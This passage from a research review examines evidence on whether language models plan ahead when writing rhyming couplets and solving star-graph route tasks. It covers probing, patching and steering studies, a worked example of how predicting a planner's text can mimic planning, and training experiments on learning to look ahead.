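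To test for backward planning, they took one second line written under steering and one written without it, removed the last word from each, and had the steered model finish both. If the words written under steering had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have reached that rhyme more often after them than after the original words. It reached the rhyme about equally often in both cases.

Their account of the mechanism explains why. The model comes close to improvising, beginning the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending make the model attend back to the end of the first line and fetch the rhyme sound from there.

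In some couplets, Qwen-3-14B had a feature for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before it wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer models that were continuing ordinary stories. At best, 10% of the continuations contained the target word, remained coherent and showed signs that the model had chosen the preceding words to fit it.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Under their definition, a model plans if it has a feature that points to a later word, and suppressing that feature removes the later word and changes both the next word and at least one word in between. They found no feature that met this standard for "habit". Features pointing to that word affected the output only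 at the final position, where they combined cues from the first line's sound and its theme of compulsion ("had to grab"). Their working hypothesis is that the model improvised, but they searched only one kind of feature and may have missed a plan stored elsewhere.

### The last word and the line break

*Where's the Plan?* tested whether 14 open models from three families use the line break to plan rhymes, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Probes at the line break could decode the coming rhyme, and their advantage over probes at the first word of the new line grew with model size. In the Gemma-3 family, that advantage rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In ordinary prose, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

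The researchers then patched activations from a run with a different rhyme into one position, in all layers at once. The table shows, for some of the models, the share of second lines that took on the new rhyme.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
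| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. When the researchers patched one layer at a time, patching the line break had its largest effect at layer 33, where 63% of the lines took the new rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%). From around layer 30, patching the last word lost most of its effect, as if the information had moved to the line break. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry it there, and patching only this route recovered 90% of the effect.

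The interval is wide because the test used only five pairs of opening lines, but the difference from the other models is far too large for that to matter. In a larger experiment, steering at the line break also worked in Gemma-3-27B but had no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. The patching experiment is less informative about backward planning because its prompts already included the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and the researchers scored only the ending.

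*What's the plan?* had found strong steering at the line break in Gemma-3-27B and also in Gemma-2-9B, a model that *Where's the Plan?* did not include. Even in Gemma-3-27B, planning does not depend only on the line break. The model still planned fairly well when the researchers stopped later tokens from attending to either the last word or the line break alone, but it failed when they blocked both.

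Results from two smaller models are a reason to read such position tests with caution. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis*, Jacopin (2026) injected a feature for "around" into Gemma-2-2B at each of 31 positions in an unfinished four-line poem. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 at every position except the last, where it jumped to 0.457. The final position had the strongest effect in 70% of 136 such tests. Jacopin found a similar spike in Llama-3.2-1B and at first presented the results as a replication of the planning site in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

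The model writes the rhyme word from the final position, so steering there can change the next word even in a model that never looks ahead. Steering at that position also fails Hanna and Ameisen's requirement that the word come more than one token later. In a July 2026 revision that corrects the point, the same intervention at the line break has no effect in either model. Jacopin uses the term "prolepsis" for a model that settles on an answer in its early layers and doesn't correct it in later ones. "Early" here means early in the processing of one token, not early in the line. The experiments fit improvisation in small models, in agreement with Nainani and colleagues.

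### Why planning can look both universal and rare

*What's the plan?* calls implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models with 1 billion parameters or more. Hanna and Ameisen write that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in Qwen-3-14B. Both studies tested Qwen-3, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement, but the studies also used different tests.

| Study | What the model had to plan | Where researchers intervened | Requirement for the words in between | Result for rhymes |
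|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | A particular word | Line break | Change to fit the new ending | Features for planned words in about half the poems |
| *What's the plan?* | A rhyme sound | Last word or line break | Point to the rhyme with the opening line removed | Passed by all 23 models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A rhyme sound | End of the opening line | Help the steered model more than the original words do | Forward planning in larger models, hardly any backward |
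| *Where's the Plan?* | A rhyme sound | Last word or line break | None | Line break matters only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Nainani and colleagues | A particular word | Wherever a suitable feature was active | At least one must change | Improvisation in Gemma-2-2B |
| Jacopin | A particular word | Every position | None | Effect only just before the rhyme word |

The two backward tests differ most in sensitivity. Suppose, with invented figures, that the words a model writes under a plan raise the chance of the right rhyme from 5% to 10% when the opening line is removed. The regeneration measure would easily detect this over a thousand lines. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model still has the opening line and still receives the steering, which might produce the new rhyme 40% of the time regardless of the words in between. A small effect from those words could be indistinguishable from noise. The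 results for their larger models did lean slightly in the expected direction.

So both descriptions can be true. Even small models seem to favour wording that leads towards a rhyme they will need. Far fewer select a word at the line break and build the sentence towards it, and the good evidence for this comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with partial support from the larger Gemma models. The claim that "language models plan" could refer to either behaviour, so it helps to check which one the evidence concerns.

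An online review, *axes of planning in llms partial lit review*, also distinguishes between deciding once what to do and re-evaluating at each step. The evidence from open models looks closer to the second. In Gemma-2-9B, *What's the plan?* traced most of the steering effect to two attention heads. These heads attend to the end of the first line at every word of the second, but they affect the choice of word only at certain points, usually late in the line. In four examples, patching these two heads alone recovered between 59% and 93% of the steering effect.

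### A changed plan or a changed prompt

Patching the activations at the last word of the opening line can change the rhyme without changing a plan. In one example, *Where's the Plan?* replaced "fright" with "fear" near the very bottom of the network, and the model ended its line with "appear". At that depth, the activations at a word probably encode little beyond the word itself, so patching them is much like retyping the prompt. A model that improvises, looking back for the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, would also have switched to a rhyme for "fear", so a changed ending after such a patch is not evidence of planning.

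This confusion is easy to make with rhyme sounds because the word the model has just read and the word it will write share a sound. Activations that encode the sound of "fright" predict the coming rhyme and help to cause it, so they might count as a plan representation merely because they encode a sound from the prompt.

The words in between help to distinguish the two. If a model used the rhyme only at the end of the line, steering it toward a new rhyme would not affect the earlier words. *What's the plan?* found that it did, so its models use the rhyme before they reach the final word. They could do this without storing a decision, since they can attend to "fright" again at each word they write. Whether to call that a plan is partly a question of terminology, but whether a decision is stored matters to anyone hoping to monitor a model, because without one there may be nothing to read at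 the start of the line except the prompt.

Information that the prompt doesn't contain is better evidence of a plan. Gemma-2-9B has a feature for words that rhyme with "night", which is also active at the line break after such a word, even though a line break has no sound. It is active there after the first line of a couplet but not after the second, when no further rhyme is due. A comparable feature in Llama-3.1-8B isn't active at line breaks, which fits the finding that steering at the line break doesn't work in that model.

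Choosing between two rhyming words is another good test, because the prompt determines the sound but not the word. Lindsey and colleagues' experiment with "rabbit" and "habit" passed it. *What's the plan?* used the same test after an opening line ending in "tight", steering the model at the line break towards either "night" or "light". Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. Planning for a specific word thus appears to be weak in these models, and perhaps stronger in larger ones. The a/an task is also a good test by this standard, because its prompt about financial records does not contain the word "accountant".

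The same caution applies to code. Nainani and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B plans the "2" in the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6 as early as the word "find". But the feature is in the first layer, and suppressing anything that early may simply disrupt how the model processes the text. Their example of arranging digits into the largest possible number is more convincing. A feature for "sort" became active in layer 17 of 26, just before the first line of code. When the researchers suppressed it, the model began a different program that never sorted the digits and failed the tests.

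### Base models and the question of origin

If base models already plan, later training on instructions can't be the original source of planning. Nainani and colleagues tested this with basic Python exercises. They took 60 that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B could solve, and their method classified 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The base model solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning exercises (54%). If its six failures had been spread at random over the 24 exercises, all six would have been planning exercises only about 1.3% of the time.

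The base model could fail a task and still have a plan. In the formula task, it had features pointing to the correct "2" and others pointing to a minus sign, which led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct one. In the digit task, it aimed for "max" and never sorted. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that the base model already does, mainly by helping it choose the right target. The samples are small, and the planning tasks may have been harder for reasons unrelated to planning.

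Other comparisons also found planning before instruction tuning, but their results differ on how much the tuning adds. In *What's the plan?*, tuned models rhymed better than their base versions and generally scored higher on planning. Hanna and Ameisen found the base versions of Qwen-3 slightly better at "an" and the tuned versions much better at "is". They attribute this to the training data, since a/an sentences resemble ordinary text while instruction tuning concentrates on mathematics.

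These results trace the beginnings of planning to training on text, where the two possible causes occur together. Jacopin argues that the pattern "is not a training artifact" because it recurs in models from different organisations, but those organisations all trained their models on human writing. Jacopin also found that putting HTML emphasis tags around the rhyme words raised the rate of rhyming in Gemma-2-2B from 78% to 81%, and took this as evidence that the model had learned from poems published on the web. Hanna and Ameisen chose tasks that models had probably seen in training, because models tend to do better on those.

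Hanna and Ameisen also give a reason why training on text may put little pressure on a model to plan. Each prediction in training follows the document's own words, so a model that wrongly predicts "a" never has to continue from its mistake. They suggest, but don't test, that reinforcement learning may encourage planning more strongly, because the model does have to continue from its earlier choices.

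Passing the full check is enough for the existence claim, at least for the task and position that the researchers tested. It doesn't settle the origin claim, because a model that had only learned to predict the words of people who plan might also pass.

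## Second check: could predicting a planner's words look the same?

A perfect predictor of planned text would pass the tests for planning even if it did nothing but predict. Suppose that a poet first settles on an end word, w, and then writes the words that lead up to it. A reader can't see w until the line ends, so the reader's best prediction of the next phrase is an average over the end words the poet might have in mind:

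P(next phrase) = Σ P(w) × P(next phrase | w), summed over all possible end words w.

A network that predicts this way must estimate w before the line begins, and that estimate affects every word in the line.

### The arithmetic of one couplet

In an invented version of the couplet about the carrot, 60% of poets who have written the opening line intend to end the next line with "rabbit" and 40% with "habit". Their intention affects how they continue after "His hunger was".

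| Next phrase | Poets who intend "rabbit" (0.6) | Poets who intend "habit" (0.4) | All poets |
|---|---|---|---|
| "like a" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| "a powerful" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Anything else | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

The last column is the predictor's output, which for "like a" is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. If a researcher suppresses "rabbit", all the weight moves to "habit", and the prediction becomes 0.10 for "like a" and 0.50 for "a powerful". The most likely phrase now suits the new ending, much as in Claude 3.5 Haiku's altered line. The predictor therefore meets both conditions Hanna and Ameisen set for planning.

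The estimate changes as the line grows. The chance that a poet intends "rabbit" and writes "like a" is 0.30, and the overall chance that a poet writes "like a" is 0.34. After "like a", the probability that the poet intends "rabbit" rises to 0.30/0.34 = 0.88. After "a powerful", it falls to 0.06/0.26 = 0.23.

The existence claim is true of this predictor, but what it represents is an estimate of somebody else's plan.

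The finished couplets can't be used to tell the predictor from the poets. A poet intends "rabbit" with probability 0.6 and then writes "like a" with probability 0.5, so the pair has probability 0.30. The predictor writes "like a" with probability 0.34 and then ends the line in "rabbit" with probability 0.88, which also gives 0.30. The figures agree for every phrase and ending because both calculations factor the same joint probability. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about actions generally, that drawing a hidden variable and then acting on it is equivalent to drawing the action from the average over that variable.

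A language model's network, though, makes no random choices. The only randomness comes from the software that picks each token. The network's activations at the line break are the same every time, so it can't select "rabbit" in 60% of runs and "habit" in the rest. If it committed to "rabbit", it would give "like a" a probability of 0.5 and "a powerful" 0.1, and its average loss on this phrase would be about 0.12 higher than if it gave weight to both words. Training on text therefore favours a weighted set of candidates over a decision. In Claude's couplet, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, which looks more like such a set.

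Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove a general result behind this example. Any assignment of probabilities to whole texts corresponds to exactly one set of next-token probabilities. Before the network converts its scores into probabilities, the score of token y after text s has the form

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y),

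where r is the token's immediate score and V is a value for the longer text. V is the logarithm of a sum over everything that could follow. If each finished line in the couplet has the logarithm of its probability as its score, the value of "like a" is log(0.30 + 0.04).

A planner would calculate this same quantity by weighing every continuation. Calculating it directly would be infeasible, since a ten-token line with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷ possible versions. Training on finished texts avoids the calculation, because the share of writers who used "like a" already reflects all the endings they went on to write.

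The proof assumes a network that can represent any function and reaches the exact minimum of its loss. Blondel and colleagues checked the result on tiny synthetic models. They acknowledge that a real network must estimate V from the preceding text alone, which may be hard to learn. The Qwen-3 models showed hardly any backward planning in couplets, so they evidently fall short of this ideal. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn, so models may develop it only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce the loss.

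### Networks that track hidden causes

Statisticians call w a hidden variable because it influences the words before a reader can see it. There is now good evidence that transformers represent hidden variables of this general kind.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. For every sequence, they calculated the belief state, which is the set of probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states after seeing the tokens so far. They then used linear regression to look for these probabilities in the network's activations.

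One of their processes emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer of this process can be in 36 different belief states, many of which imply the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later ones. A network trained only to predict the next bit represented these states separately rather than merging those with the same next-bit prediction. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but only loosely matched distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). So next-token training can produce representations that distinguish between different futures even when the next-token prediction is the same.

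The same seems true of large models that never trained on such processes. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. They chose processes that the models could learn to predict well from the prompt. Probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. When the researchers wrote an unrelated belief into the same part of the activations, the predictions became much worse, so the models were using the belief states.

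Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid a variable in ordinary-looking prose, which is closer to poetry than letters from a random process are. While Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents, Jerpelea steered it at every token along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average before moving to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone.

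A probe on this student identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full access to the steered teacher. The student's activations also matched the ideal observer's beliefs moderately well (R² = 0.49). A control student, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of moving around the ring, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the match therefore came from recognising the current direction in the words, and less from knowing how the directions follow one another.

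The hidden states in these experiments moved at random, so nobody planned anything. The experiments show that a network trained to predict will often represent whatever hidden cause shaped its data. If that cause is a poet's choice of rhyme, the representation will look like a plan. The parallel is incomplete because a poet's w refers to one particular word several tokens ahead, while Jerpelea's directions affected each token as it came. Readings of beliefs in natural text also need care. According to *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a group of features can form the expected shape merely because each covers a different range of contexts, even if the network doesn't encode any mixture of possibilities.

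### An account with no end word

A network could produce the figure of 0.34 for "like a" without summing over end words, by learning that 34% of second lines continue this way after such an opening. This is the correlation-only account, and Shiller gave the best argument for it in an early LessWrong post. In a poem, a line ending in "true" often precedes a line ending in "you", so the words of the second line tend to be ones that come before "you". Shiller imagined training GPT-3 on poems with the second word of every rhyming pair removed. The model might still follow a "true" line with a line that leads naturally to "you".

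Shiller also tried tasks on which looking ahead should have helped GPT-4. It failed to unscramble "broke he saw the" into "he broke the saw", apparently because it used "saw" as a verb and left itself no good way to finish. Much stronger models have since appeared, and failure on one task is weak evidence about others. Still, the example shows that a model that writes fluently can fail to look ahead on an easy problem.

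However, the imagined experiment wouldn't rule out a representation of w. The poets chose the remaining words to lead up to the missing last words, so estimating a missing word would still improve the predictions of the words before it. Even this network might therefore learn to represent "you". Both accounts predict lines that lead towards a rhyme.

Interventions can distinguish planning from a learned correlation. If the network stores only a link between opening lines and next phrases, either there is no representation of "rabbit" to suppress at the line break, or suppressing it changes only the final word. Suppressing it in Claude's couplet also changed the line's grammar, which is strong evidence against the correlation-only account for that case. That account remains plausible for many couplets in smaller models.

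A network may also learn the route through w because it can require storing fewer numbers. Suppose the network must learn how likely each of 1,000 phrases is after each of 1,000 opening lines. Storing these links directly takes a million numbers. If the opening lines affect the phrases only through 20 end words, the network needs 20,000 numbers to link opening lines to end words and another 20,000 to link end words to phrases. Direct links may take fewer numbers for a few common rhymes, but the end word becomes a useful summary when the poems are varied enough.

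### Forcing an off-plan phrase

If a poet has just settled on "rabbit" and someone else adds "a powerful" to the line, the poet still remembers the chosen word and may find a way back to it. The ideal predictor uses only the text on the page, so its estimate for "rabbit" drops from 0.60 to 0.23. The off-plan phrase test uses this difference. A researcher forces a phrase that suits a different ending, lets the model continue many times, and counts how often it still reaches the original target.

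Ortega and colleagues explain why a predictor behaves this way. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and a model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random and then assigns a probability of 1 to the prize being in that box, because the expert's choice was always right in the training data. The model mistakenly treats its own action as evidence about where the prize is. If it treated the choice as an intervention from outside, it would still give each box a probability of one half. Similarly, treating a forced phrase as an intervention would leave the probability of "rabbit" at 0.60.

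When a model writes a poem, using its own words as evidence does no harm, because there is no hidden fact to get wrong and the update keeps the ending consistent with the earlier words. The network also receives the same text whether a phrase was forced or the model wrote it, so the model can't treat the two cases differently. If its couplets match the poets' distribution, it must end in "rabbit" 23% of the time after "a powerful", whoever supplied the phrase. A model that ends in "rabbit" much more often has therefore departed from that distribution.

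Using the test this way requires knowing what the poets would have done, which nobody knows for real text. Steering partly avoids this problem. In the example, "a powerful" is five times as likely with "habit" as with "rabbit", so it divides the odds on "rabbit" by five, from 1.5 to 0.3. A researcher can measure that factor in the unsteered model and then steer the line break towards "rabbit" until 90% of ordinary continuations end in "rabbit", or odds of 9 to 1. An ideal predictor with changed estimates of w would again divide the odds by five after the forced phrase, reducing the probability of "rabbit" to 64%, while a model that keeps its target would stay near 90%.

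The backward-planning test by Hanna and Ameisen came close to this, since the steered Qwen-3 models sometimes had to finish a line written for the old rhyme. This made little difference, probably because the words carried little information about the rhyme, though the models may instead have kept to their target rhyme. Without steering, the models produced the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time after the original words and nearly 60% after the steered ones. The first figure is too high because the researchers had selected couplets that the model rhymed successfully. A cleaner test would use two end words with the same sound, like "rabbit" and "habit", so that the opening line doesn't determine the answer.

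Revising the target doesn't rule out planning, since a good planner might also abandon "rabbit" after an awkward phrase. A model might keep its target because it makes poor use of the new words, or because steering has pushed its activations outside their normal range. The activations at the line break can't change when later words arrive, so the researcher has to look for revision at later positions or in the finished lines. If a model does hold firmly to its target, text prediction alone is a poor explanation, and later reinforcement learning is a plausible cause. Even then, the representation of the target could have come from human text.

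A plan that becomes more certain as the model writes is weaker evidence of planning, because the ideal predictor's estimate for "rabbit" also rises from 0.60 to 0.88 after a fitting phrase. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* reports plans that become more certain in this way. It argues that human prompts are slightly unfamiliar to a model, so its early plans are uncertain and shift, then settle as the model reads more of its own text.

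In the paper's first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B each produced 69 sequences of 60 guesses at people's heights. Regressions on the activations at a comma predicted tokens eight positions later, and the fit improved along the sequence, reaching an R² of nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1 for Qwen. But the models always wrote their most likely token, which can make sequences repetitive and therefore predictable. The paper also describes no held-out sequences for these regressions, and a regression on thousands of activations can easily fit 69 examples closely.

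The second experiment compared the models' first new number after 64 real random samples with their first number after 64 samples of their own. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the real samples and 9.4 after its own. Across seven means, Llama's average changed significantly for five, moving closer to the true mean for three and further away for two. Qwen's didn't change significantly for any. This is modest support for the idea that a model's own text makes its plans more stable, but the paper didn't test ordinary prose.

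### Human text and search results as teachers

Leela was trained on the share of search visits that each move received, while a text shows only the one token the writer used. A learner that sees only single choices needs about 290 examples of the same situation to estimate a share of 75% to within five percentage points. Most passages occur only once, so a language model has to pool evidence from similar ones. Learning from single tokens is therefore slower and noisier, but the prediction that minimises the loss is the same.

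The chess targets also came from one strong searcher, which usually chose better moves than the network could without search. Text comes from many people, who plan in different ways. Some poets choose the rhyme first, some improvise, and many do a little of both. Botvinick and Toussaint, in *Planning as inference* (2012), note that people plan under tight limits on memory and attention, and use shortcuts that give good enough results. A model trained to predict their text has to match their bad plans as well as their good ones, so its training favors deep look-ahead less than Leela's did.

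Text includes the end of the writer's plan, which the chess targets lack. In a poem, the word the writer was aiming for appears a few tokens later in the same document, where it also becomes a training target for the language model.

Finished text doesn't show whether its writer planned ahead, revised or got lucky, which complicates the idea of planned data. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a writer never looks ahead and begins half of all second lines with "like a" and half with "so very". Lines that begin with "like a" reach a rhyme 40% of the time, and the others 10%. The writer throws away every line that fails to rhyme. Of the lines that survive, 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05) = 80% begin with "like a". The writer seems to have chosen that opening for the sake of the rhyme, but only discarded the drafts that didn't rhyme.

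A network can learn a representation of w without training on text written by planners. It needs text in which endings and earlier words depend on each other, and selection among unplanned drafts can produce that. This barely helps the origin claim for human text, since writers do plan, and throwing away failed lines is itself a slow kind of search. Still, a training set could contain the same patterns without anyone having thought ahead.

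### How much of the confound carries over

One could argue from the worked example, and from the evidence that transformers represent hidden causes, that the confound carries over in full from chess. On this view, we should expect to find "rabbit" at the line break in any good model of human poetry, so finding it gives almost no support to the claim that pressure alone would have produced it.

One argument for a weaker carry-over is that poems don't specify how a network should produce them, such as by storing candidate words at a line break or changing a sentence's grammar to suit one of them. Human writers are also noisier and less consistent teachers than a chess search. Yet larger models plan more, and many models trained on similar text hardly plan their couplets at all, so the data can't be the whole explanation. The size of the network and how much each task matters to the loss, neither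 of which comes from the writers, must also play a part.

On a more radical view, inferring a plan and making one are the same computation. Botvinick and Toussaint describe planning as assuming success and then inferring which actions would make that assumption most plausible. For the writer with the two openings, assuming a rhyme raises the probability of "like a" from 50% to 80%. Repeating the inference from 80% gives 94%, and further rounds approach certainty. A predictor trained on the surviving lines also arrives at 80%, so it matches the first round of a planner who wants a rhyme.

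*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) shows that the match is exact for planning that also rewards variety in the actions, provided that each action has a fixed result. Writing by oneself meets this condition, since adding a given word to a text always gives the same longer text. The planner works backwards from the end to calculate the probability of success from each point. The logarithm of that probability plays the same role as V in the result of Blondel and colleagues.

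The equivalence weakens when outcomes depend partly on chance, for instance when another person in the conversation speaks next. Someone who assumes success may infer that luck will help. Levine notes that simple inference then favours very risky actions with a small chance of a large reward. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues conclude in *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) that planning under uncertainty is a distinct type of inference, and that the usual types are adequate substitutes only when chance plays a small part.

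For a couplet, the "one computation" view is largely right about a network that estimates w and uses the estimate, and it is a good reason not to dismiss such planning as mere imitation. But it does not affect the origin claim, because two networks can learn the same computation in different ways. Of the other two views, full carry-over is the safer assumption for a base model whose target shifts with each new phrase as an ideal predictor's would. The weaker version becomes more plausible if a model keeps targets that its human teachers would have dropped, or plans where their text gives it nothing to infer.

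## Third check: training experiments that separate planned data from pressure

Researchers who train small networks, instead of studying finished models, can choose both the data and the training signal. They can then test whether planner-made data is enough for a network to learn to plan, and whether such data is necessary.

### A task where every training answer is a correct plan

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) gave language models a route-finding task on star graphs. A star graph is a map on which several branches of equal length lead away from a central point. The model has to write the route from the centre to the end of one branch. A small example has three branches, with random numbers as the names of the points:

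- 7 → 12 → 45 → 3 → 88
- 7 → 31 → 9 → 60 → 24
- 7 → 52 → 18 → 77 → 6

The model's input lists the twelve links in random order rather than in this layout ("60 24", "7 52", "45 3" and so on), followed by the start, 7, and the goal, 24. The correct answer is 7, 31, 9, 60, 24.

Nothing about the three links that leave 7 shows which one to take, so choosing 31 requires looking ahead. The easiest method is to work backwards: 60 leads to 24, 9 leads to 60, and 31 leads to 9. After 31, the route has no more forks.

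In ordinary training, most of this answer is far too easy to predict, because the network always sees the correct earlier part of it (a practice called teacher forcing).

| Answer so far | Next token | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 31 | Trace the branch back from 24 |
| 7, 31 | 9 | Find the link that starts with 31 |
| 7, 31, 9 | 60 | Find the link that starts with 9 |
| 7, 31, 9, 60 | 24 | Find the link that starts with 60, or copy the goal |

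Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup rule the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once the network has learned the rule, the last three tokens add almost nothing to its loss, so only the 31 is left to train it to trace a branch. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) likewise describes the cheat as absorbing the supervision from all but one token of the answer.

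The researchers trained several networks on 200,000 graphs of one shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the percentage of routes that GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model already trained on web text, got entirely right. In the "first step only" column, the network had to predict just the first step.

| Branches | Steps to the goal | Guessing | Ordinary training | First step only | Dummy tokens | Reversed route |
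|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 50 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 19 | 50 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

After ordinary training, the model picks a branch at random. To confirm that the model was using the cheat, the researchers supplied a random first step and let it continue. Except on the graphs with 20 branches, the model followed that branch to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. A smaller transformer and a Mamba network, which has a different architecture, did no better when trained from scratch.

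The program that generated these exercises laid out the branches first and then picked the end of one as the goal, so it didn't plan. But its answers are exactly what a perfect planner would write, so the result is still relevant to data made by a planner. A network can train on 200,000 correct plans and still not learn how to choose one, even if it learns everything else about them.

### Why the first step is hard and what makes it learnable

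The first step is hard to learn on its own, and the cheat takes away the help that the later steps could have given. The "first step only" column rules out the explanation that the cheat damaged the network's ability to learn the first step. If it had, removing the rest of the route should have helped, and it didn't.

Suppose for each of four steps, the network could learn any of ten simple operations, such as "find this number in the list and output the number just before it". Only one of the 10⁴ combinations traces the branch correctly. With 19 steps, there are 10¹⁹ combinations. A combination with three correct operations out of four still ends at an arbitrary point, so its loss is no lower than that of a random guess and doesn't indicate that the combination is nearly correct. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under stated assumptions, that learning in such cases takes time exponential in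 the number of steps. They also list exceptions, including short routes and networks already biased towards repeating one operation.

One remedy replaces the answer so far with dummy tokens, so the network has to predict 31, 9, 60 and 24 from the map alone. It can easily learn to predict 60, which comes just before the goal, then use that to learn 9, and then 31. In GPT-2 Large, accuracy did rise first on the later steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan reason that this model must compute and store the whole route before it outputs the first step. If so, it has a plan in the sense of the existence claim, but they didn't check this by patching.

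The remedy is unreliable. It failed on the longest and the most branched graphs in the table. The smaller transformer learned only the easiest graph this way, and Mamba learned none. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also found the method inconsistent. In the same setup with 200,000 graphs, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports better results from training a network to predict its own future activations, but calls these results inconclusive.

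Reversing the route works almost perfectly. If the network has to write 24, 60, 9, 31, 7, every step is a lookup. But reversal removes the need to look ahead, so it doesn't teach the network to plan.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories pose the same problem. In their example, Bob attacks his friend Alex and later turns out to be a double agent. The story's author must decide that Bob is a double agent before writing the attack, but a model that has already read about the attack can learn to explain it without learning to set it up. They didn't test this, but the behavior they describe resembles how Qwen-3 wrote its couplets, with little preparation for the rhyme.

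Planning is probably easier to learn from real text than from a star graph, where a partly correct trace does not lower the loss. In real text, even a rough guess at the end word makes the words before it slightly more predictable, which lowers the loss slightly.

### How many steps a network can learn to search

Next-token training can work on this task when the branches are short, although *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) says it fails even with enough data. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained networks to output only the first step, each on graphs of a single depth. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters, starting from random weights, solved most graphs when the goal was three steps away but failed when the goal was four steps away. This agrees with Bachmann and Nagarajan's results, since the shortest branches in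 their experiments had four steps.

The small network concentrated its attention on the links of the correct branch in the graphs with three or more branches that it solved, but spread its attention almost evenly in the graphs it failed. This suggests that it had learned to work backwards from the goal, although no training answer demonstrated this. Attention patterns are weaker evidence than an intervention would be. The network also never outputs the intermediate points, so the result shows at most an internal search, rather than a plan that the model goes on to carry out.

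Much larger models did only a little better. After training on the task, Qwen2.5-7B also reached three steps, and Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o reached five. Xu and colleagues couldn't train GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, but it reached seven steps with worked examples in its prompt and its reasoning switched off. Their standard for success was lenient, since a model only had to score detectably above chance for one of five branch counts. These larger models were also trained on a great deal of human text, so their results provide little evidence about whether planning needs planner-made data.

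The limit seems to come from finding the method rather than carrying it out. Large models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, yet models trained on shallower graphs could handle up to eight. Xu and colleagues also cite work by Saparov and others in which small transformers, trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems, searched at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly. Mathematical results also support this explanation. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a transformer with k layers that looks ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, or 33 for eight layers, and proves that training can reach this construction, given suitable examples of written-out reasoning.

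Written-out reasoning also helped greatly in *The Depth Ceiling*. When the training answers included the backward trace, models solved graphs with twenty steps after only 20 training updates. The researchers then gradually removed the written steps from the small transformer's training, so that it had to do more of the reasoning internally. The transformer reached six steps on graphs with two branches, twice the depth it had reached when trained on answers alone.

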